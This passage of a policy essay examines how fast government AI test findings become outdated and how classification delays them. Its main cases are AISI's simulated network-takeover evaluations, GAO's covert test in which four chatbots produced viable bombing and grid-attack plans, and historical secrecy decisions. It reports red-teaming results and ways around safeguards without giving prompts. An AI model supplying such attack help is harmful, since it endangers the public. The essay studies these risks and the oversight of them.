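In July 2025, a CAISI team tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could use in that session. A demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, describes rapid exchanges between the testers and the company to resolve such flaws. After a fix, that success rate no longer applies to the current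 product.

How long a finding stays current depends on who receives it. If the developer learns of the flaw on the day of the test, it may fix the flaw and make the finding obsolete within days, which is the best outcome. If an agency keeps the flaw from the developer for six months, the finding could stay current for all six because the flaw would still be there.

As a report ages, it can understate some risks and overstate others. Suppose a report published in spring gives a model's score on a chemistry test and describes a weakness in its refusals. By autumn, the developer's new model may know more chemistry and refuse harmful requests more reliably. The old score then understates what the new model could do without safeguards, while the described weakness overstates how easily the public could get harmful help from it. Assuming that risk has generally risen, or generally fallen, would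 correct only one of these errors.

A developer's fix may also block only the requests described in a report while related ones still work, and a later update may undo the fix. An official should therefore test a weakness again before assuming it is fixed.

### One network test, repeated after a month

The best public example of a finding that aged quickly comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

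Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment.

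By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model with further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, also completed "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts.

The jump from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints had been equally good, chance would have given the newer one a lead at least this large nearly one time in five (by a one-sided Fisher exact test, a standard test for small samples). The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence, since no model had completed that simulation before. It also fits the earlier point about negative results. AISI warned in April that Mythos Preview's failure on the simulation did not necessarily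 mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections. Anyone reassured by that failure would have been out of date within about a month.

Anthropic had given AISI a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name and had not replaced the model with a successor. As AISI noted, estimates of frontier capability can change without a new release. Checking only for a successor would miss such a change, so the release intervals in the table probably overstate how long an exact score stays accurate.

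A score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview kept improving up to that limit. AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. An attacker with more money than the testers might therefore get better results from the same version, which is a reason to record the budget next to the score.

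The same evaluation shows how quickly tests can become too easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. In a separate set of tasks that AISI uses to measure trends, it solved the six longest every time. AISI is now building harder tests with active defenders, because tests without them will soon no longer distinguish between the best models.

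### How far an old result understates the frontier

When a finding is used to represent the whole frontier, a simple formula can roughly estimate how outdated a delay makes it. The formula needs a quantity that has grown at a steady rate. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI uses 80% reliability. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

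Call the delay *d* and the doubling time *D*, both in months. The delay contains d/D doubling periods, and the frontier value is multiplied by two in each. So by the end of the delay, the frontier has grown by a factor of:

2^(d/D)

AISI's estimates of *D* have fallen. In November 2025 it thought the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. For software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests. The three values give these factors:

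| Delay | *D* = 8 months | *D* = 4.7 months | *D* = 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

If the frontier time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, it will be about 1.35 times the figure in a finding after a delay of eight weeks (the median release interval), about 2.7 times after six months, and about seven times after a year. Because this error compounds, cutting a review from twelve months to six removes far more of it than cutting one from two months to one.

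If the 16-minute time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the frontier would reach about 39 minutes after six months and 94 minutes after a year. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the trend. GPT-5.5 came out less than seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and on every attempt it solved five of the six tasks that AISI estimated at more than eight hours. AISI cannot measure either model's time horizon precisely because its suite has too few long tasks to show where they start to fail.

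AI progress comes in jumps, which is a problem for any formula that assumes smooth growth. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. When Mythos Preview appeared, even a week-old finding about the best available model was badly out of date. During a quiet stretch between releases, a finding could have waited two months with almost no loss.

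The doubling times are uncertain. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the six-month factor could be between 2.3 and 2.8. That range doesn't account for more basic problems with the measurements. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

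### Why task length is not risk

A time horizon seven times as long does not mean seven times the danger, partly because the formula compares the frontier with an old finding. A report that the older model could handle 16-minute tasks remains correct, since that model hasn't changed. The result is an understatement only if a reader takes it as a guide to what the best current model can do.

Risk also tends to change at thresholds. An increase from 16 minutes to 39 might make no difference to a criminal who needs a model to run a two-day operation unaided, but a much smaller increase could matter a great deal if it let the model finish the last step of an attack it had never completed before.

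Time horizons also don't account for some conditions of a real attack. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker already had access to the network. A real attacker needs a target, a way in and a usable model, and may face safeguards that the testers had switched off. Defenders have access to better models too, and may use them to find and repair flaws first. AISI also cautions that models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

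The doubling times come from software and hacking tests, so the evidence here doesn't support applying them to biology or chemistry findings. A model that handles programming tasks seven times as long may be only slightly better at helping a novice in a laboratory, where physical skill and equipment also limit what the novice can do.

The formula is best used to rank delays. It gives a reason to worry more about a year's delay than a month's, and to attach a test date to every score. Using it to estimate harm would give a false impression of precision.

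### Delays without classification

Findings can also arrive late when nobody classifies them, as with a 2026 government audit. That spring, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). In less than 12 hours of testing, each chatbot refused some requests but supplied information that could help an attacker. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable but noted that a real attack's success would depend on other circumstances.

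GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814). The public waited roughly five to seven months for the result, depending on when in the spring the tests ended.

The report was released 33 days after it was finished, but the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. After the tests, investigators consulted experts, visited sites to check the plans and asked the companies for comments, and the companies' letters date from October. A faster secrecy review would not have shortened this work, much of which made the finding more reliable. On some visits, for instance, investigators found high walls that the plans didn't account for and mistakes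 in the chatbots' maps.

By November the companies had newer products than the ones tested. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, and OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 models by autumn. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the tests were done months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT. Google made a similar point about its own models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology since the tests, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

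OpenAI offered the most specific evidence that the finding had become dated. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI said three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and the new model refused the requests that had led to them.

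OpenAI ran this check itself, and GAO's report did not independently verify it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Replaying old requests is also an easier test than facing a determined person who changes tactics after each refusal. The result suggests that OpenAI had dealt with the particular failures GAO found, but investigators testing GPT-6 Astra from scratch might have found others.

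GAO accepted much of the argument that its results were temporary. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the four products. GAO also found that ordinary customers of four leading companies could get dangerous help from products with safeguards in place, and this broader finding probably stayed current longer. A new model from each company would justify repeating the tests, but not assuming that the problem had gone away.

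GAO also withheld its prompts and methods, and did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan, so that nobody could use the report to repeat the exercise. In its October letter, quoted by Scripps News, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Months after the tests, a company that could have acted on these details was still waiting for them.

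Scientific trials can take just as long. Hong and colleagues ran a biology trial in mid-2025 to see how much the AI models of the time helped novices with laboratory work, and published it in February 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Trials with human participants need time for recruitment, laboratory sessions and analysis, so their results will probably always describe models that are no longer the newest. But they can show whether the help makes a difference to what people manage to do, which a quick automated test cannot.

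Agencies can also decide not to publish. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a conference looking for weaknesses in several AI systems as part of a NIST programme. They found 139 new ways around safeguards. NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so the explanation rests on unnamed sources. If they are right, the report was not withheld because of classification, and a deadline on secrecy review would not have got it published sooner.

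AISI's publications show that a government body can be much faster. It published its first Mythos Preview results in the same month the model was announced, and its GPT-5.5 results soon after that model was released. AISI had already built the simulated networks and could run each new model through them with little human involvement, whereas GAO's investigators had to work through conversations by hand, then check the plans on the ground. Anthropic had also given AISI access, so testing could begin early. A government that wants timely findings therefore has to prepare its tests before the models arrive, even if its secrecy review is quick.

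## Who can act on a finding while it is secret

The fourth premise is that a secrecy decision comes too late for the people who need the finding. Five groups might need it: officials who advise on a release, the developer's safety staff, operators of networks and equipment, outside researchers, and legislators. Each group has its own deadline, and some can read a secret finding on the day the testers write it up.

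There is a good argument that slow publication does little harm. Officials and developer employees with security clearances can have the finding at once, and they are best placed to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. Publication would mostly add readers who can do neither, and some would be attackers. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, secrecy gives the software's maker time to repair it before attackers know where to look. Security researchers already follow this practice, usually telling the maker first and publishing after a repair is ready or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed.

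### Officials who advise on a release

An official with a worrying finding can recommend that the developer postpone a release, limit who gets the model or add safeguards. The advice has to come before release because the options afterwards are worse, and almost none remain if the model's weights are published. Where officials have only a 30-day access period before release, as in the 2026 classified review, they have to test the model, write up the results and give their advice within those 30 days.

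Classification barely slows this group, because most of its members already have clearances and some can watch the tests. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

A clearance only makes a person eligible to read secrets, though. Whoever holds the finding must also decide that this person needs it, and an official who advises on a release may not know that a relevant test took place. That could delay access by days, or longer if two agencies disagree about who should see the result. But a senior official can resolve these problems without declassifying anything, so the fourth premise is mostly false for this group.

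### The developer's safety staff

Safety staff can train the model to refuse a type of request, add a filter or hold back a capability. This is easiest before release. Afterwards, someone else might discover the same weakness before staff have fixed it. When the government's result is unclassified, the government and the developer can exchange information quickly, as they did when CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

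If the result is classified, each employee who reads it needs a clearance. A 2004 law set a goal of deciding most applications within an average of 60 days. In late 2024 the average was roughly eight months for a new Top Secret clearance and between four and five months for a Secret one. Those averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases. GAO has listed the clearance process among the government's high-risk programmes since 2018, partly because of delays, and has urged officials to check whether their time targets are based on evidence.

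Even if the wait for a Top Secret clearance has halved since 2024, it is still about four months, twice the median interval between a developer's best models. A company therefore needs cleared people in place before an alarming result appears, and an agency generally has to sponsor them. Clearances are also normally limited to US citizens, which excludes many researchers at AI companies.

The company also needs somewhere to keep the information. A firm that stores classified documents must have a facility clearance, and it cannot sponsor itself for one. The most sensitive intelligence must stay in specially accredited rooms, where staff may not bring their phones.

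A cleared engineer who has read the finding may still be unable to use it. To repair a weak refusal, engineers typically run the harmful prompts against the model many times, train it on similar examples and test it again. They do this on large commercial computing clusters that the government has not approved for classified information. Loading even one classified prompt onto such a cluster would be a security violation. The engineer could write new prompts, but any that repeated the classified part of the originals would also be classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, but that doesn't by itself give the company a classified place to retrain its model.

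Suppose three of a company's 60 safety staff have security clearances (the numbers are invented). They could tell a chief executive who was also cleared that the release should wait, but they could not explain to the other 57 staff what to fix.

The executive order lets an agency head disclose classified information to otherwise ineligible people in an emergency, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A weakness in an unreleased model would rarely be that urgent.

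Classifying a finding may only slow a developer's decision to delay a release, but it can keep the developer from fixing the problem. How often it prevents a fix depends on which details are secret. If a joint test used the developer's own method and unclassified questions, the developer's engineers may already know everything they need.

### Operators who must patch

Operators, such as power companies, hospitals, banks and cloud providers, can install an update, replace equipment or disconnect it. Their deadline depends mainly on when attackers can use the flaw. It has little to do with the tested model's successor, because a flaw in a power company's software remains after the model that found it has left the market.

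Measure everything from the end of the test, as with the reporting lag *R*. Let *P* be the time an operator needs to make the repair after hearing of it, and *A* the time until attackers can exploit the flaw. The operator is safe if:

R + P < A

If attackers will need 26 weeks and the repair takes two weeks, the warning can take almost 24 weeks and still leave time for the repair. If the repair takes two years, the operator will be exposed for 18 months even with a warning on the first day, and each week of delay adds a week of exposure.

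Silence can increase *A*, because a published flaw is easier to exploit, but it also increases *R* for every operator who depends on the public announcement. It helps those operators only if it delays attackers more than it delays the repair. The argument for silence is strongest when one software company can repair the flaw and update millions of devices automatically, since hardly anyone else has to know. It is weak when thousands of operators must each find and replace old equipment.

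Keeping a finding secret may not gain much time. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected advanced AI hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year. CyberScoop noted that their joint statement did not specifically cite classified sources. According to the CSIS think tank report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has such capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Both forecasts concern hacking in general, so a rival could find a particular flaw much sooner or never find it.

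Few people at an ordinary utility are likely to have clearances, and those who do cannot share a secret with the uncleared engineers who maintain the equipment. The usual solution is a tear line, a part of a secret report written so that uncleared people may receive it. The name comes from the idea of tearing off the releasable part of the page and handing it over.

In a hypothetical report on an industrial controller, the secret part might record that a particular AI model took over the controller in four of ten attempts, explain the method, and add that a foreign group has been looking for the same flaw. The part shared with the operator might read: "AI tools can now exploit this controller. Disable remote access and install the latest update within 14 days." The operator can act on that without knowing which model the testers used or what intelligence agencies had learned about the foreign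 group.

Someone with authority still has to approve the text below the tear line, but if the testers write it along with the report, nobody has to apply for declassification later. However, an instruction to disable remote access gives attackers a hint about where the flaw is, and an operator who doesn't know the reason for it may delay the work, especially if it is expensive.

A tear line can let an operator act because the operator can follow the instruction without seeing the evidence. It is less useful to the developer's engineers, who need the evidence to make a repair, and to outside researchers, who need it to check whether the finding is right.

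### The cryptography warning of 2 December 2026

A recent warning about encryption is an example of this kind of partial sharing. On 2 December 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

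According to The Paypers (2026), a payments industry publication, the agencies assessed the discoveries with the technology companies involved. The agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain such capabilities eventually, and called for faster upgrades. They did not identify the affected systems or give technical requirements or specific timelines. An official declined to say which companies had made the disclosures, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report.

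The agencies' main reassurance was that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The literal wording allows for an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread threat later. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* interpreted this as the stronger claim that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. A bank deciding what to replace first would want to know which reading was right.

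The NSA gave more practical advice in separate guidance, aimed mainly at the government's most sensitive networks and their contractors. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. None of these methods is approved for national security systems, and the agency did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

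The guidance worked like a tear line because it gave instructions without revealing the discovery behind them. There is no sign that the agencies wrote it as a tear line, or that the discovery was formally classified. If the companies made the discovery with their own models and staff, the government may not own or control it, and the secrecy may rest on an agreement to withhold details until operators have upgraded. The case is therefore better evidence about selective sharing than about the speed of classification.

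Some companies knew more than the public did. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice after private briefings, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a significant share of internet traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but said he could not give all the details yet, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. He advised people to assume that the discovery affected RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, the two methods that protect much of the internet.

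Cloudflare moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The briefing may well have prompted the change, although the company had been preparing since 2019 and could move faster than most.

Nobody has published the dates needed to work out how long the sharing took, and the joint statement described the disclosures only as recent. The best clue is a rumour that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned on his blog on 24 November. He wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI labs were withholding at least one major cryptographic discovery, but later struck the comment through, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). If he had heard about the same discovery, it existed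 at least eight days before the public warning. But the rumours may have concerned other research, and the government could have known for one day or several months.

Silence caused problems even in that short time. By 28 November an app developer was repeating a rumour that a lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" because the labs stayed silent. Operators had to decide whether to believe a rumour that attackers could also read.

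An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and wait for a way to read it, a strategy that the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes as "harvest now, decrypt later". A later upgrade cannot protect messages already copied, so it may already be too late for some data. If the discovery eventually makes old traffic readable, each week before the upgrade exposes another week of messages, however long attackers take to develop the method.

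The upgrade itself, however, takes years. An executive order of June 2026 gave agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert the main parts of their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. A few weeks' delay in the warning adds little to a project of that length. Knowing which system to convert first could save much more time, but the agencies withheld that detail, among others.

### Outside researchers

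Outside researchers can check a finding, learn whether it is more or less serious than the testers believed, and design a defence, ideally before officials or operators make expensive decisions based on it. Classification generally prevents them from doing any of this. The few who get clearances may have to submit later papers for prepublication review.

Anthropic handled another cryptographic finding very differently that same week, publishing it on 30 November. The research concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic's unreleased models had helped find a theoretical attack that would need an enormous quantum computer. Prince and an unnamed US official both said this was separate from the government's warning.

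Anthropic showed drafts to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, a newly formed panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, expected others to improve the attack soon. The panel still urged organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the old ones. It also recommended the highest security level each application could support. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, thought it would take many more breakthroughs for the threat to become real.

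Operators could use this advice, since the obvious reaction to a weakness in the new standards would have been to delay switching to them. The experts could warn against delay because they had seen the mathematics. When the NSA's warning came two days later, outsiders had nothing comparable to examine. In Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi could say only that the warning strengthened the case for upgrading but didn't justify panic, and that any claim of broken 256-bit curves was still a hypothesis.

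Anthropic could publish safely because nobody could use its attack in practice. For a working attack on today's encryption, a small review group that agrees to keep the details private for a while would be a reasonable compromise. Such a group can catch errors, but researchers outside it can't build on the finding until the details are public.

### Legislators

Members of Congress can hold hearings, fund testing and change the law. They usually work toward a vote or a budget that is months or years away, so they can often wait for a finding longer than one model stays current. They also rarely need an exact score. For a bill on testing before release, knowing that several generations of models have passed a dangerous threshold is more useful than knowing that one model succeeded in three out of ten attempts.

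Members of Congress can receive classified information by virtue of their office, without a clearance, but their aides need one. The executive branch may limit sensitive briefings to certain committees or leaders. If the agency is willing to share a secret finding, a committee can hear about it in a closed session within days.

Classification blocks public argument about a finding. A senator who learns in a closed session that a model can help disable a power grid cannot cite the result in a speech, and voters and outside experts cannot question it. GAO, by contrast, published its chatbot tests, and a senator promised hearings soon afterward. A finding that arrives a year late can still be useful to legislators, but one that stays secret for the standard ten years will probably come too late for the debate it could have informed.

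## Earlier secrecy decisions made under time pressure

The government has had to decide whether to keep viruses, identification schemes and software flaws secret, and it made some of those decisions quickly. This is evidence against the fifth premise, that the government cannot make secrecy decisions faster. One reason to believe the premise is that much of the secrecy system grew up around nuclear weapons, which change slowly, so officials rarely had to hurry.

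### Why delay costs little for a warhead

Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the W76 warhead in the 1970s for the Trident missiles on American submarines. It entered service in 1978. Between 2008 and 2018 the government refurbished the warheads to extend their design life from 20 years to 60, so some could still be in service around 2040.

A six-month review of a report on the W76 warhead would take less than 1% of the weapon's 60-year service life. But six months is more than three times the median time between the release of a leading AI model and its developer's release of a better one.

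A country trying to build its first bomb could learn a lot from a design that the United States retired long ago, which is one reason Restricted Data has no end date. Designers, maintenance crews and others who need the information for their work already have clearances and secure computers, so a slow decision about public release mostly affects historians.

So the slowness of nuclear secrecy is weak evidence about how fast officials could go. They have had little reason to find out.

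### The bird-flu papers

In August 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 is a dangerous virus, but it does not spread easily between people. Both teams had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans.

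The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether publication would be safe. The board advised the journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone recreate the virus. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared the full papers would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

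The date of the first advice below comes from *H5N1*, an online timeline, and most of the other dates come from a chronology by the National Academies.

| Date | Step | Days since first advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2011 | Board advises withholding details | 0 |
| 20 December 2011 | Government announces the advice | 20 |
| February 2012 | World Health Organization (WHO) holds a technical meeting | |
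| 30 March 2012 | Board recommends publication | 121 |
| 20 April 2012 | Government accepts the new advice | 142 |
| 2 May 2012 | Kawaoka's paper appears | 154 |
| 22 June 2012 | Fouchier's paper appears | 205 |

Officials never classified the papers. The board could only give advice, and the delay depended on the authors and editors agreeing to wait.

The board changed its mind mainly because it had better information. At the WHO meeting, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do, then revised both papers. The board then spent two days questioning the authors, flu experts, journal editors and security specialists. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications.

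The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers were unlikely to help an attacker soon. According to the NIH, the government's medical research agency, the board had also seen new, unpublished data on how the virus was spreading. The data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognize dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately and that surveillance was too weak to benefit from it in the near term.

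The government took only 21 days to accept the second recommendation, HealthDay (2012) reported in April. Most of the five months went to getting better evidence and arranging for the right people to meet. If the majority was right, a December deadline would have led to a faster but worse decision.

The papers were still relevant after the 142-day wait because the mutations they described would matter for years. An AI model's score would have been more out of date after the same wait, because a developer releasing models at the median pace would have brought out two successors by then.

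The board also complained that the government had no workable way to share sensitive details only with people who had a legitimate need for them. Vaccine researchers could have used such a channel to get the full papers in December while the argument about publication continued. Because there was none, keeping the details from attackers also kept them from many people who could have used them well, which probably made the redacted version harder to defend.

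### The secrecy order on the Fiat-Shamir scheme

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret even if it has no stake in the invention, which the executive order on classification does not allow.

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out how the government can keep private inventions secret. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publishing an application might harm national security, he makes it available to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would be harmful, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely, a year at a time. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, cites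 a 1980 House report that called this right to compensation "more illusory than real".

In July 1986, the Israeli computer scientists Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige applied for a US patent on a way for a person to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. A smart card would hold secret numbers and use them to answer random challenges from a card reader. Someone who recorded the exchange could not use it to impersonate the card later. The scheme is usually called Fiat-Shamir, after an earlier paper by two of the inventors.

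According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, the patent application mentioned "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. The office had six months to impose a secrecy order, and it did so at the Army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline. The inventors had to warn every American who had seen the research that unauthorized disclosure could bring two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both.

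By then they had spent a summer describing the scheme at universities and at two large conferences in California. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, whose organizers were now supposed to destroy their copies.

Shamir wrote to the organizers for advice, and they told their colleagues. Several computer scientists called the NSA, as did a *New York Times* reporter who was preparing a story. Within two days of these calls, the government lifted the order. The official reason was that the inventors were not US citizens. The NSA declined to comment, but in his talk in New York on 26 May, Shamir thanked its staff for their help.

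A quick decision helps only if the agency also promptly tells the people it affects. Shamir did not receive official notice until about a month and a half after the order ended, and until then he had no formal assurance that he could speak. Since the notice reached him before the New York talk, the order probably lasted no more than three months, so his wait for notice was probably at least half as long as the order itself.

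The case was also unusually easy because nobody had to weigh the scheme's value to an enemy against its value to banks. Pentagon spokesmen said the Army would not have asked for secrecy if its reviewers had known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. Landau thinks the government would probably have lifted the order even without the NSA.

In 1977 the University of Wisconsin's research foundation applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there, and the NSA requested a secrecy order. The university's chancellor protested, and the press covered the story. The government lifted the order in June 1978, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

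The other order concerned a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two fellow engineers in Seattle planned to sell. The NSA evaluated it in April 1978, and two of its directorates opposed secrecy. One official argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late for secrecy to work. A third directorate disagreed, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security". This account comes from an NSA document excerpted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). The government lifted the restriction in October, about six months after the evaluation.

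Most secrecy orders last far longer. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of Patent Office figures, lists 6,155 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2023. During the next year the office imposed 356 new orders and rescinded 40, fewer than 1% of the total. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors, who may have little reason to object, but the law requires an agency to decide every year whether each order is still necessary.

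The review requirement was weaker still during the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950. Secrecy orders could run without review until March 1979, according to a 1980 House report.

The Patent Office's initial screening is more encouraging. *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* (Outerbridge, 1987), a post to an online discussion group, reproduces an Associated Press story about it. A Patent Office lawyer told the AP that the office had received 125,000 applications the previous year and sent about 6,000 to the Defense Department, which therefore did not have to review about 95% of them. About 150 applications led to secrecy orders, though Landau puts the number of new orders at about 350 a year.

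Patent staff screen patent applications against a list of sensitive subjects. Nestor notes that the 1971 version included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Such a broad list is quick to use but catches many harmless inventions. Under a current USPTO rule, the office does not publish an application under security review until at least six months after filing or three months after referral, whichever is later. This gives the agencies some time to respond before an invention becomes public.

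Secrecy review of patent applications works less well if the inventor has already disclosed the invention. Nestor argues that patent reforms in 2013 worsened this problem by widening the exceptions for inventors who disclose their work before they apply. A similar problem arises if AI developers release a model before officials decide whether its capabilities are secret.

### Deciding whether to disclose software flaws

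The Vulnerabilities Equities Process comes closest to a standing system for quick secrecy decisions. It covers flaws that the government knows about and the public does not. Intelligence agencies can use such a flaw to break into an enemy's computers, but the software's maker needs to know about it to protect everyone else. ("Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests.)

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is the process's current charter. It favours disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw. The main steps date from an earlier charter of 2010, as described by Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, and the 2017 version has the same basic time limits:

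1. The agency that has the flaw submits a description and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. A secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. The agencies have five business days to respond.
4. If they cannot agree, experts present their arguments and a review board votes.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw should do so within seven business days.

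An undisputed flaw can therefore go from the secretariat to the software's maker in 13 business days, or less than three weeks. A disputed one could take about seven weeks, not counting any appeal, because it has to wait for a vote by the board, which normally meets once a month but can meet sooner.

If the board withholds a flaw, it reviews the decision a year later. If the agencies learn that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw, they must reconsider within one business day. Neither review has to wait for a complaint like Shamir's from an outsider.

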